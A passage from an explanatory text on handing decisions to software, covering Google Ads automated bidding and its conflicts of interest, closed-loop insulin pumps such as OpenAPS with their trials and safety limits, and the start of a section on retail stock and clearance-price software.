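Advertisers on AdWords, now called Google Ads, at first bid for each showing of an ad, and later for each click. An advertiser chose keywords, such as "shoes", and set the most it would pay for a click on each. The same bid applied in every auction for that keyword. Google's *Leave the math to us* (2009) argued that a single bid is too high in some auctions and too low in others. For example, a shoe shop that doesn't ship abroad gains nothing from foreign clicks, but may profit from clicks by people who include "cheap" in their search.

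In September 2007, Google introduced Conversion Optimizer, which took over setting the bid for each click. The advertiser instead set a maximum cost per conversion (a sale, sign-up or other result it wanted). According to Google's *New CPA bidding product available* (2007), the software used the campaign's past results to choose a new bid for every auction, and a campaign needed at least 300 conversions in the previous 30 days to use it.

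The advertiser still paid per click, so it bore the cost of bad predictions. If clicks cost $1 each and the software predicts that 5% will lead to a sale, the predicted cost is $20 per sale. If only 4% do, the advertiser pays $25 per sale. Another Google product charged only when the customer acted, but its ads appeared only in certain places on other companies' websites.

Advertisers could take this decision back. Google's *Top Conversion Optimizer tips* (2008) promised that a campaign would return to its old bids if the advertiser opted out. This may not have worked smoothly at first, since Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Releases Adwords CPA Bidding Tool, Conversion Optimizer* (2007) quoted an early user struggling to restore his old bids. By mid-2009, the software was managing about $1 billion in annual spending.

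Google's *Target CPA Bidding* (2010) then let advertisers set the average they wanted to pay for a conversion instead of the maximum. This change can cost an advertiser much of its profit, as the example below shows.

Later in 2010, Google launched Enhanced CPC (cost per click), a compromise in which advertisers still set bids manually and software adjusted them. Google's *Increase ROI & Conversions with Enhanced CPC* (2010) described a seller of model aeroplane kits with a maximum bid of $0.30. The software might bid $0.32 when somebody searched for "model airplane kits" and $0.20 for "model airplane", which had produced fewer sales. It could exceed the seller's maximum by at most 30%, so no click could cost more than $0.39.

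Google began to remove that cap in June 2017. According to Google's *AdWords improvements for Enhanced CPC* (2017), the software would still try to keep the average cost per click below the advertiser's maximum. The maximum had changed from a limit on every click to a goal for the average, much as the limit on the cost of a sale had changed in 2010.

Google ended Enhanced CPC for search and display ads in March 2025. Campaigns still using it went back to manual bidding, according to Google's *Enhanced CPC (ECPC)*. Advertisers lost what Search Engine Land's *Google Ads to deprecate enhanced CPC for Search and Display Ads* called the lightest-touch form of automation. The main alternative to manual bidding is Smart Bidding, Google's name for strategies that choose every bid to meet a goal, such as an average cost per sale or a return on advertising spending.

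### How an automated bidder chooses its bids

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019), in *Autobidding with Constraints*, set out the bidder's problem mathematically. All three worked at Google. Suppose that winning auction j costs pⱼ and brings a predicted vⱼ sales, and that xⱼ is 1 if the bidder wins and 0 if it loses. With a budget B and a target average cost per sale T, the bidder should

maximise Σ vⱼxⱼ

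subject to Σ pⱼxⱼ ≤ B and Σ pⱼxⱼ ≤ T × Σ vⱼxⱼ

The standard way to solve this is to give each constraint a weight. The budget's weight, β, is the number of extra sales that one more dollar of budget would allow. The target's weight, α, is the number that one dollar of permitted overspending against the target would allow. If a constraint isn't holding the bidder back, its weight is zero. Winning auction j is worthwhile if the sales it brings exceed what it uses up:

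vⱼ − βpⱼ − α(pⱼ − Tvⱼ) > 0

Rearranging this gives

pⱼ < k × vⱼ, where k = (1 + αT) / (α + β)

The multiplier k is the same in every auction. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the price pⱼ is the highest rival bid. A bidder that always bids k × vⱼ therefore wins exactly the auctions worth winning, without knowing the prices beforehand.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is $20 per sale, the budget is ample, and three clicks are for sale:

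| Auction | Chance of a sale | Best rival bid | Cost per expected sale | Bid with k = $50 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.00 | $10 | $5.00 | Wins |
| 2 | 5% | $2.00 | $40 | $2.50 | Wins |
| 3 | 1% | $0.60 | $60 | $0.50 | Loses |

The bidder pays $3.00 for an expected 0.15 sales, or $20 per sale. Any k between $40 and $60 gives the same result. With a single manual bid, an advertiser couldn't buy the first two clicks without the third, because a bid high enough to win auction 2 also wins auction 3. Buying all three would raise the average cost to $22.50 per sale.

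In practice, the right k isn't known in advance, so the software has to keep adjusting it. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey written entirely by Google researchers, describes a simple method for keeping to a budget. After each auction, the software compares what it paid with the average the budget allows per auction, then bids slightly lower if it paid more and slightly higher if it paid less.

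*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) proves that a common multiplier is exactly optimal when each auction sells one ad position and no bids tie. If bids tie, it can miss the best outcome by a few auctions. The rule fails in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, because a higher bid also raises the price. Google's ad exchange, which sells space on other companies' websites, switched to first-price auctions in 2019.

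### Why an average target can waste money

The bidder in the example paid $40 per expected sale in auction 2, twice the target, because the cheap sales in auction 1 kept the average down. This can happen whenever only the target constrains the bidder, because β is then zero and k = T + 1/α, which is always more than T.

Suppose that each sale earns the advertiser $30 before advertising costs. The same three auctions then give these results:

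| Instruction | Auctions won | Spending | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One manual bid of $1.50 | 1 and 3 | $1.60 | $1.70 |
| Maximum of $30 per sale | 1 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Average of $20 per sale | 1 and 2 | $3.00 | $1.50 |
| Average of $30 per sale | All three | $3.60 | $1.20 |

In this example, automated bidding with a maximum beats manual bidding because it skips the third click, while automated bidding with an average target does worse than manual bidding, although it produces more sales. In 2009, Google told advertisers to enter what a conversion was worth to them, which was sound advice when the figure was a maximum. But if an advertiser enters the full $30 value of a conversion as an average target, and there are enough auctions, the bidder keeps buying until the average cost per conversion reaches $30 and no profit is left.

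An advertiser can avoid this by setting a lower target. In the example, a target of $10 brings the profit back to $2.00. To find the right target, the advertiser has to look at the cost of the extra sales rather than the average cost. Raising the target from $10 to $20 adds $2.00 of spending and 0.05 sales, or $40 per extra sale, which is more than a sale is worth. KampaignLab's *AI Max Is Now the Default for Some Google Search Campaigns* (2026), an advertising agency's guide, lists this marginal cost among the things advertisers can use to regain control.

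### When every advertiser uses one

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta also proved that when all advertisers bid this way in a second-price auction with one ad position, the total value of the ads they win is at least half of what a central planner could achieve. They gave an example in which it is almost exactly half.

A version of their example has two shops and two ads. The first ad is worth $11 to shop A and $100 to shop B. The second is worth $90 to A and nothing to B. Each shop's software maximises the total value of the ads it wins, without spending more than that total. The best allocation gives the first ad to B and the second to A, for a total value of $190.

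But nobody else wants the second ad, so A gets it free. Its software then has $90 to spare and uses a multiplier of 11, so it bids $121 for the first ad. B bids $100 and loses. A has paid $100 for ads worth $101, which its target allows, and B can't win without paying $121 for an ad worth $100 to it. The total value is $101, or 53% of the best possible.

If both shops had bid what each ad was worth to them, B would have paid $11 for the first ad and A would have paid nothing for the second. Automated bidding raises the seller's revenue from $11 to $100 and nearly halves the value the shops get from the ads.

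The example is a worst case, and the one-half result doesn't estimate how much real markets lose. The result also measures "liquid welfare", the most that advertisers are able and willing to pay under their budgets and targets, so a market can reach 100% while advertisers make no profit.

The 2024 survey describes later auction designs that sometimes give the ad to the second-highest bidder when the top two bids are close. With two bidders, this raises the guarantee to about 53% or 56%. The guarantee can be much higher if the seller can estimate what each ad is worth to each advertiser. If the estimates are always between 80% and 100% of the true value, the seller can guarantee 90% by using them to set minimum prices and adjust the ranking of bids.

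*Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis, 2026) reports less encouraging results for advertisers who maximise value minus cost within a budget. The guarantee is 50% in second-price auctions, 46% in first-price auctions and 39% in generalised second-price auctions, which sell several ad positions on a page and charge each winner according to the next bid down. The survey reports that generalised second-price auctions have no general guarantee for bidders that maximise sales under a target.

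The survey cites work showing that three automated bidders can keep adjusting to each other in an endless cycle, even where a stable outcome exists. *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) adds that finding a stable outcome close to the best one is a hard computing problem.

### Recommendations that apply themselves

Google Ads also recommends changes to campaigns, such as new keywords or a different bidding strategy. Advertisers originally decided whether to make each change. They can now let Google apply the changes automatically, much as landlords can with the auto-accept setting for rents.

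Google's *About applying recommendations automatically* says that advertisers can view a queue of the changes due on a given day and dismiss any they don't want. This puts the feature at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer allows time for a veto and then acts. The veto is useful only if somebody checks the queue, and the advertisers most likely to turn the feature on are those who want to spend less time on their accounts.

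An advertiser enrols through a settings page, where it can select changes one by one or in two bundles. *Making it easier to manage automatically applied recommendations* (Jenks, 2022) introduced the bundles, which come with boxes already ticked. "Maintain your ads" covers routine work such as removing redundant keywords. "Grow your business" includes switching to automated bidding and moving keywords to broad match, which shows ads for more related searches. An advertiser that accepts the second bundle may therefore hand over its bids without separately deciding to.

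Google promises that automatic changes won't raise the budget. But they can adjust the target cost per sale, and a higher target can increase spending within the same budget. In the three-auction example, moving the target from $20 to $30 raises spending by 20%. The software can also remove negative keywords (searches for which an ad must not appear) that conflict with other keywords. The advertiser's three main controls are budgets, targets and exclusions, and the software can change the last two if the advertiser has ticked the relevant boxes.

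Google keeps fairly good records of auto-applied recommendations. According to its *Manage auto-apply recommendations*, the change history shows which user enrolled the account and when, so an advertiser can find out whether an employee or an outside agency did it. Google also shows how often it applied each type of change in the past week, but it sends a weekly email only to users who have turned on those notifications. Advertisers can switch off any type of change at any time, but they have to go through the change history to deal with changes Google has already made.

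### Performance Max, AI Max and the loss of older options

Performance Max goes further by letting software choose which of Google's services show the ads. Advertisers can run an ordinary search campaign instead, but few seem to have been deterred. AdExchanger's *Google Touts Its AI Ad Tech Adoption And New AI Max Features* (2026) reported that the number of advertisers using Performance Max had grown from one million to four million in a year.

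AI Max, announced in April 2025, brings similar automation to search campaigns. It matches ads to searches beyond the advertiser's keywords, rewrites the ads' text and chooses which page of the advertiser's website each ad links to. Advertisers can turn off each feature separately.

At first AI Max was optional. In April 2026, Google said that from September it would automatically move campaigns to AI Max if they used any of three older features: a broad match setting for the whole campaign, automatically created text, or Dynamic Search Ads, which build ads from the advertiser's website. In August, Adegbola (2026) reported in *Google sets AI Max migration timeline for Search campaigns* that Google had postponed the move for Dynamic Search Ads until 2027.

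KampaignLab says the September move had no opt-out. Under30CEO's *Google Ads AI Max Auto-Upgrade Hits Small Advertisers* says advertisers could avoid it by turning off the older feature first. Both can be right, because turning off the feature kept a campaign out of AI Max but still meant losing the feature. After the move, advertisers could turn off individual parts of AI Max but couldn't restore the old set-up. In 2008, by contrast, opting out of Conversion Optimizer brought back the previous bids.

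Advertisers also have an incentive to switch. Google now shows ads in AI-written answers to searches, and its vice-president for search advertising, Brendon Kraham, told AdExchanger that AI Max and Performance Max were the best ways to appear there. He also argued that people now type longer, more complicated searches that advertisers would struggle to match with keyword lists.

Advertisers still have some controls. Digiday's *Google AI Max moves out of beta* lists settings for location and brands, guidelines for the text, and reports on individual searches. A newer feature, AI Brief, lets advertisers describe their message, audience and restrictions in ordinary language, according to Digiday's *The Rundown*. This is easier than compiling lists, but less exact. Software can check whether a search contains a forbidden word, but if it is told to avoid bargain hunters, it has to decide who counts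 as one.

Google's tools for AI agents are more limited so far. *Google Ads API Developer Assistant gets major AI agent upgrade* (Adegbola, 2026) describes an August release that helps programmers write software for Google Ads, fix problems and produce reports, but doesn't run campaigns by itself.

### When the seller also does the bidding

Google earns what advertisers spend, so its interests and theirs can diverge even if its software follows their instructions perfectly. In the example with a $30 sale, the advertiser's profit falls each time Google's revenue rises. According to the 2024 survey, when every bidder has reached its budget or its target, the seller's revenue equals liquid welfare. In that situation, an improvement in "efficiency" is an increase in Google's revenue.

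A seller that runs the bidding also learns the most each advertiser will pay. In *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms*, Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026) give an example of what this knowledge could be worth. One buyer values a stock of advertising space at $10 but has only $6 to spend, and another values it at $4 and has $4. At a single price, the seller earns at most $6. If it charges each buyer a different price, it can sell 60% of the space to the first for $6 and the rest to the second for $1.60, earning $7.60 in total. Caragiannis and colleagues warn that such pricing could raise legal problems, and don't claim that any platform uses it. They also show that a common method, which scales down each buyer's bids to fit its budget and charges everyone the same price, earns at least half the maximum revenue.

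An advertiser could avoid the conflict by using another company's bidding software, but that software would have less information. Google's software can take into account the searcher's location, language, browser and operating system, and which partner website is showing the ad. *Enhanced CPC* (2010) introduced Google's Enhanced CPC to advertising agencies as a way to add this information to their own bidding strategies. An outside program could choose the basic bid, and Google would adjust it. The end of Enhanced CPC removed that combination for search and display ads, so advertisers there now face a starker choice between independent software and software that uses Google's information.

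In 2009, Google argued that automated bidding benefited everyone, because it showed people more relevant ads and increased advertisers' profits. The argument has some merit, since advertisers who lose money will eventually spend less. But an advertiser that watches only its average cost per sale may not notice that the last part of its spending loses money.

The other part of Google's answer is that advertisers have a choice. When AdExchanger asked Kraham whether manual campaigns would last, he said the future was "definitely more automated" but that advertisers "have the agency and choice to use it". That is true of bidding, where Google still offers a manual option. It is harder to reconcile with the September move, in which Google made the change unless the advertiser acted first.

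### Whether automation improves returns

Google says that advertisers who use all of AI Max's main features get 7% more conversions, or conversion value, at a similar cost than those who use only its search matching. Its figure for Performance Max is 27%. Both are Google's own averages. The 7% compares two groups that already use AI Max, so it does not measure how AI Max compares with a campaign run by hand.

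If the cost per sale stays the same, 7% more sales means 7% more spending. But if "similar" means that the average cost per sale rises by 3%, spending goes up by about 10%, and the extra sales cost, on average, 46% more than sales did before.

The sales may not be new either. Marketers told Digiday that AI Max had spent money on irrelevant searches and taken sales from their other campaigns. If AI Max reports 40 sales while another campaign falls from 100 to 70, the advertiser has gained only ten. One agency founder expected reported conversion rates to rise while the reasons became less clear, partly because Google estimates some conversions with a model. Digiday spoke to only seven marketers, and they were less hostile to AI Max than the industry had been to Performance Max, which many called a "black box". Google still measures the results of the ads it sells, but in September 2026 it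 added a single report to help advertisers judge AI Max, according to MediaPost's *Google Ads Enhances AI Max, Enables Unified Reporting* (2026).

A better test would resemble the one in Trane's cooling plants. An advertiser could use automated bidding in some randomly chosen regions and manual bidding in others, then compare total profit in its own accounts. Comparing total profit would also account for sales that merely moved from one campaign to another and purchases that customers would have made without seeing an ad.

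Small advertisers can't realistically do this. At $8 a click, a budget of $2,000 a month buys 250 clicks, which produce ten sales if 4% of them lead to a sale. Each group in the test would need roughly 1,600 sales before a 7% difference could be distinguished from chance, which would take this advertiser more than a decade. Google can measure such differences easily because it can combine data from many advertisers, so small firms have to rely on Google to tell them whether its software is worth using.

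## Insulin pumps: from dosing advice to automatic delivery

A bad bid costs an advertiser a few dollars, but too much insulin can kill a patient. People with type 1 diabetes don't produce insulin, the hormone that lets the body take sugar (glucose) out of the blood, so they have to take it for life. If they take too little, their glucose stays high, which damages the body over years and can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much can lower their glucose so far that they lose consciousness.

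The usual target is a glucose level between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A sensor under the skin estimates the level every five minutes. A pump delivers insulin in a slow, continuous flow, called the basal rate, and in single doses, called boluses, which people take for meals or to correct a high reading.

Even "fast-acting" insulin takes over an hour to reach its peak effect, according to OpenAPS, an open-source project whose software controls insulin pumps. A dose therefore acts on glucose levels that haven't been measured when it is given. A pump also can't remove insulin, so if a dose is too large, the pump can only stop delivering more while the person eats sugar.

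### One cycle, every five minutes

OpenAPS's original algorithm goes through these steps:

1. It reads the sensor and the pump's record of recent doses, and works out how much insulin is still active in the body.
2. It forecasts where glucose will end up: current glucose − (sensitivity × active insulin). Sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers that person's glucose.
3. It calculates the basal rate that would bring the forecast to the target if the pump ran at that rate for 30 minutes.
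4. It reduces the rate if it exceeds a cap, sends it to the pump and checks that the pump has accepted it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that glucose is 220 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers it by 50, and one unit is still active. The forecast is then 170, so the person needs one more unit to reach a target of 120. Delivering that unit over half an hour adds 2 units an hour to a normal rate of 1, so the software sets the rate to 3. It caps the rate at the lowest of the pump's own maximum, three times the day's highest scheduled rate, and four times the current scheduled rate. If the normal rate is 1 all day, the software can set at most 3 units an hour, however high the forecast. Five minutes later, when the pump has delivered only a sixth of the extra unit, the software recalculates the rate from a new reading.

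The formula doesn't account for food. More advanced versions compare how fast glucose has changed over the last 15 minutes with the rate expected from the active insulin, and project the difference forward for a while.

Strictly speaking, this software is not an optimiser, because it calculates one dose from a formula and a few if-then rules without comparing alternatives. Other pumps use predictive control, the approach that the section on cooling described. A typical version is

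choose doses u₁, …, u_N to minimise Σ (gₖ − g*)² + λ Σ (uₖ − b)², subject to 0 ≤ uₖ ≤ u_max

Here gₖ is the forecast glucose at step k, g* is the target, b is the usual dose, and λ sets how strongly the controller keeps to that dose. The controller gives only the first dose, then recalculates with the next reading. This version is flawed because, with a target of 100, it penalises a forecast of 60 no more than one of 140, even though 60 is a low and 140 is harmless. A designer has to penalise lows more heavily or add a constraint that rules them out.

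Users usually can't check how a manufacturer has done this. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, note that many commercial algorithms are trade secrets. OpenAPS is designed to use the arithmetic patients already use to calculate their doses, so that they can see why it acted. Bainbridge recommended much the same for any computer whose decisions people have to monitor.

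*The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes* classifies two American systems, Tidepool Loop and the iLet, as predictive controllers. A third system, Inreda's, uses an older method that responds to how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing.

### From a louder alarm to a closed loop

Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, first wanted a louder alarm because she slept through the one on her glucose sensor. She and Scott Leibrand, whom she later married, also wanted him to see her readings from 20 miles away, so he could call an ambulance if her glucose was low and she didn't answer his texts. Once they had the sensor's data on a computer, they added an algorithm that forecast her glucose and alerted her on her phone or watch when she needed to act, though she still gave herself every dose.

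Lewis used this advisory version for about a year, according to Beyond Type 1's *The Future of OpenAPS with Dana Lewis*. She and Leibrand then met Ben West, who had worked out how to send commands to certain Medtronic pumps, and in December 2014 they connected the algorithm to her pump. The work took two weeks, though Leibrand had announced at a conference that they would finish by their wedding the following August. An early OpenAPS history dates the automatic system to autumn 2013, but that date fits the advisory version better.

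The system had only given advice because it had no connection to the pump, and the couple closed the loop as soon as they had one. Lewis told Quantified Self's *Do It Yourself Diabetes* (2015) that she had to make about 300 decisions a day and found it exhausting. Google's operators had a similar complaint about their cooling recommendations, but they worked in shifts, whereas Lewis could not act on advice while she slept. She also expected to wait three to ten years for an approved product.

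She was in an unusual position to judge the risk because, unlike a landlord or an advertising platform, she would have suffered all the harm from a bad decision herself.

Some people were content with advice. In 2015, a contributor to *Empowered citizen 'health hackers' who are not waiting* used OpenAPS's code to build a phone app that did not connect to a pump. The app still helped significantly because it analysed the data every five minutes, without the frustration and impatience that had affected the user's own decisions.

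### The order in which approved pumps took over

Manufacturers first automated the safest action, which was stopping insulin. Medtronic's MiniMed 530G stopped delivery when glucose fell below a threshold, and later pumps stopped it when they forecast a low. Stopping insulin by mistake raises glucose for a while, whereas an unnecessary dose can cause a severe low. Unless the user raises one of its limits, OpenAPS also mostly withholds insulin and won't increase the basal rate to treat a high reading.

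The next products were "hybrid" systems, which also raise the basal rate but leave meals to the user. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first in September 2016. *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy* notes that the supporting study lasted three months and had no control group. The study compared patients only with their own results from a two-week run-in. Tandem's Control-IQ later added automatic boluses to correct high readings.

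A hybrid pump works at several of Sheridan and Verplank's levels at once. It controls the basal rate directly, but the user still decides the dose for a meal, usually with help from a calculator. Ekhlaspour, Tabatabai and Buckingham add in *A Review of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* that the user also has to respond to alerts and keep the pump in automatic mode.

Meals are the hardest part to automate because they need a lot of insulin, preferably before glucose starts to rise. But users often misjudge the carbohydrate in a meal or forget to enter it, according to *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*. People using the iLet enter only whether a meal is usual, larger or smaller. As of January 2026, Lal and colleagues knew of no commercial system that regulators had cleared for use without meal announcements.

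### What the trials compared

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) led a six-month trial of Control-IQ in 168 people aged 14 to 71. The researchers randomly assigned two-thirds to automatic delivery and the rest to a pump and sensor without it. The CREATE trial, published in 2022, made a similar comparison over 24 weeks in 97 people aged 7 to 70. The trial used a modified version of AndroidAPS, a phone app that runs OpenAPS's algorithm.

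In the CLOSE-IT trial, everyone had automatic delivery but half stopped announcing meals. Lal and colleagues summarise its preliminary results. *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (Nimri, Battelino and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial that compared dosing advice from software with advice from physicians.

| Trial | Difference between the groups | Time in target range |
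|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | With or without automatic delivery | 71% against 59% |
| CREATE | With or without automatic delivery | 71.2% against 54.5% |
| CLOSE-IT | Without or with meal announcements | 66% against 69% |
| Nimri and colleagues | Software or physicians recommended settings | 50.2% against 51.6% |

After adjustment for differences at the start, automatic delivery added 11 percentage points to time in the target glucose range in Brown's trial (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or 2.6 hours a day. The open-source system in CREATE added 14 points (9 to 19), or 3 hours 21 minutes. The larger gain doesn't show that the open-source system is better, because the intervals overlap, CREATE measured only the last two weeks, and its control group got slightly worse during the trial. Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026), in *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable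 glycemic outcomes*, found similar results for open-source systems and Tandem's pump in young Canadians, although the patients weren't randomly assigned to a system.

In Brown's trial, automatic delivery cut the time spent below 70 mg/dL by about 13 minutes a day. Its increase in time in range therefore did not come with more lows, as it could have if the controller had simply given more insulin. Neither group had a severe low, and one person in the automatic group had ketoacidosis. But 112 people using a system for six months make only 56 years of experience. At 95% confidence, having no severe lows in that time is compatible with a rate as high as one per person every 19 years, or over 50,000 a year among a million users.

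Both trials separate the effect of automatic delivery from that of the equipment fairly well, because everyone had a pump and a sensor. But many people in Brown's control group kept their own pumps, and everyone knew which treatment they were getting. The automatic group also made 68 unscheduled clinic visits, or 0.6 per person, against 0.2 in the control group. Most were to collect supplies or deal with a device.

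Other trials compare treatments that differ in more than automation. In *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults*, 26 people with type 2 diabetes on dialysis spent 53% of their time in a narrower glucose range with automatic delivery and 38% with standard treatment. But they couldn't see their sensor readings during standard treatment, so part of the gain may come from using those readings at all. In *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023) also hid the readings from people on standard treatment. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* sets out a larger trial of 244 adults in which the control group also has a sensor.

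None of these trials isolates the effect of having software deliver doses instead of recommending them. That would require a group who received the same software's doses as advice and entered them by hand, up to 288 times a day. The timing of the gains suggests that such a group would do much worse. In Brown's trial, the largest difference came at 5 a.m., when the median time in range was 89% with automatic delivery and 62% without. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm, which aims for a lower glucose level in the second half of the night, but a sleeping person could not have entered the doses needed to reach that level.

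### What advice achieves by itself

Nimri's trial tested a slower kind of decision, the adjustment of pump settings every three weeks. For six months, 108 people aged 10 to 21 received new settings recommended either by software called DreaMed Advisor Pro or by physicians at specialist centres. The software was non-inferior, meaning its results were not worse than the physicians' by more than a margin set in advance. Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020) reports three severe events in the physicians' group and none in the software's, too few to show the software is safer.

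In an earlier comparison using the same software, physicians looking at the same patients agreed with each other only about half the time on whether to change a setting and in which direction. The software's advice matched theirs about as often, so matching physicians is in this respect a modest achievement. A physician who reviews the advice will disagree with much of it even when nothing is wrong, so disagreement is a poor sign of an error.

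Advice on individual doses has done less well. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of ABC4D, a calculator that learns from a person's past meals, in adults who inject insulin. It brought no improvement over an ordinary calculator in the 33 people analysed. They accepted 79% of its meal doses, compared with 94% of the ordinary calculator's, and made larger cuts to the doses ABC4D recommended. The trial doesn't show whether they rejected good advice or the advice was no better to begin with. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* reports that another adviser, which recommended doses in real time, also did not significantly increase time in range in a three-month trial of 80 people.

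These results can't be compared directly with the gains from automatic delivery. People who inject insulin can't adjust it every five minutes, so good advice can help them less.

### Giving up meal announcements

The CLOSE-IT trial comes nearest to isolating a single step of the handover, the end of meal announcements. Adults used AndroidAPS for 12 weeks and announced their meals. The researchers then randomly chose half of them to stop announcing meals for the next 12 weeks. Stopping lowered time in range by 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day (95% confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 1.7). That met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, although the lower end of the interval would mean losing about an hour and a half a day.

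Many people would probably accept half an hour a day outside the range if they never had to count carbohydrates again. The trial can only measure how much control they would give up for that convenience. Its participants had also just spent three months on a well-adjusted system, and it excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets. Lewis co-wrote the review that reports the trial.

In a smaller study, Pancreas4ALL, 16 teenagers at a camp spent three days using exact carbohydrate counts, three using rough meal announcements and three using no announcements. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% under all three conditions, but the study was too small to detect modest differences. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describes a trial of a different system, CamAPS HX, in 24 teenagers whose glucose was above target. The trial compares eight weeks without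 meal announcements with eight weeks of each teenager's usual pump treatment plus a sensor. Because the automatic period also used a faster-acting insulin, this trial won't isolate the effect of automation as well as CLOSE-IT does.

### Faults in approved and home-made systems

In March 2019, during Brown's trial, the researchers found a serious software fault in Control-IQ. It could wrongly stop insulin for up to several hours, or give an unwanted bolus when delivery restarted. They suspended automatic mode for 33 patients, for a median of 14 days, and the patients controlled their pumps manually until an update was ready. Nobody was seriously injured. The published results include this period, so they reflect some of the fault's effects.

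An app can also cause harm without choosing any doses. In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app because the app could repeatedly crash and restart, which drained the pump's battery. A cap on insulin doses does not prevent the pump from shutting down in this way.

*Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* recounts that the FDA warned against unauthorised diabetes devices in 2019, after a patient using a home-made system received an accidental insulin overdose. It is hard to estimate from one overdose how often such accidents happen, since nobody knows exactly how many people use these systems. Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness*, followed 558 people who had started using Loop, another home-made system. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73%, but the study had no control group, and people who build their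 own pump controller are probably more careful than most.

The stronger argument for authorisation is that it makes somebody responsible for finding and fixing faults. Brown's trial had an independent safety board and a manufacturer that could send an update to patients' homes. Oliver, Reddy and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Open source automated insulin delivery* that the legal and risk frameworks for home-made systems were still undefined. The division between authorised and home-made systems has since become less sharp. The FDA has cleared Tidepool Loop, which grew out of the home-made software, and international experts have published a consensus statement supporting the use of open-source systems.

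### Caps, fallbacks and alarms

OpenAPS at first allowed its software to change the basal rate but not to give boluses. Pumps limit the size of a bolus but generally not how often they give one, so a fault that repeated the same command could deliver a lethal amount. A program stuck sending "give 1 unit" every five minutes would deliver 12 units in an hour, while one stuck sending "run at 3 units an hour" would deliver only 3, because repeating the command doesn't change the rate. Knight Capital's router lacked this protection, because every repeated order bought or sold more shares.

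The pump itself enforces a maximum basal rate and ignores any command that exceeds it. OpenAPS's designers chose limits low enough that a patient could counteract the worst possible malfunction by eating.

Basal changes alone are too slow for meals, so later versions also give small boluses. Before each one, the software lowers the basal rate, often to zero, to offset the extra insulin if the meal turns out smaller than expected. It also checks the pump's dose history and reservoir level, and delivers at most a third of the insulin it calculates is needed, so that if two controllers mistakenly dosed at the same moment, the patient would receive at most two-thirds of the calculated amount. These are good checks, but they run in the software that chooses the dose, whereas the original restriction relied on the pump.

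AndroidAPS's *OpenAPS features* lists fixed limits on total active insulin, such as 3 units for a child and 12 for an adult. The adult limit has to allow for large meals. If someone's glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, 12 units without food would lower it by 600 mg/dL, so the limit alone cannot prevent an overdose.

When readings are missing or contradictory, OpenAPS returns the pump to its preset basal rate, much as Google's cooling plants return to their conventional rules. This fallback works even if the software crashes, because each rate change expires, typically after 30 minutes, and the pump then returns to its preset rate without needing a command.

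Alarms are less dependable. One system that predicted lows 15 minutes ahead detected 93.5% of lows in past data, but also gave 2.9 false alarms a day. A user who learns to ignore alarms, or sleeps through them as Lewis did, won't eat the sugar that OpenAPS's safety limits depend on.

Even in the most automated systems that Lal and colleagues describe, the user still has to deal with equipment failure. If insulin leaks out before it reaches the body, the controller counts it as active and forecasts a fall in glucose that doesn't happen. The user must then work out what went wrong, replace the tubing and choose a dose by hand. People who no longer announce meals get much less practice at choosing doses than people on hybrid pumps, who do it at every meal.

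## Shop stock and clearance prices: what human overrides are worth

Retailers can measure the value of human judgement more easily than insulin researchers can. A chain can let managers override its software for some products or stores and not for others, then compare the profits. Several chains have done this or something close to it. Zillow's failure left open whether a firm gains or loses when experts correct its software one decision at a time. In these chains' results, the answer differed between retailers, and even more between products.

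### How the software chooses stock and prices

Stock software forecasts demand for each product until the next delivery. It then weighs the profit from one more sale against the loss from one more leftover, much as Littlewood's rule does for airline seats. Stocking an nth unit is worthwhile if

P(D ≥ n) × m > P(D < n) × c

Here D is demand, m is the profit on a unit that sells, and c is the loss on a unit that doesn't. If a tub of yoghurt earns $1 when it sells and loses $2 when it expires, the shop should stock another tub only if the chance of selling it is above two-thirds. The software subtracts the shop's current stock from the target level and orders the difference, usually in full cases.

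For a clearance sale, the software forecasts how much will sell at different prices and picks the prices that should bring in the most money. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes the company rules that the software also has to follow at the Spanish fashion chain Zara. A price can't rise during the sale, so a manager who cuts one too early can't undo it. Basic tops that cost €19.95 before the sale can't become cheaper than those that cost €14.95, and once two groups of products reach the same price, they have to share a price for the rest of the sale.

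### Two experiments with car parts

FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a car-parts retailer that supplies nearly half a million parts, while an average store has room for about 25,000. Software identifies the parts most likely to sell in each store, and a handful of managers can override it.

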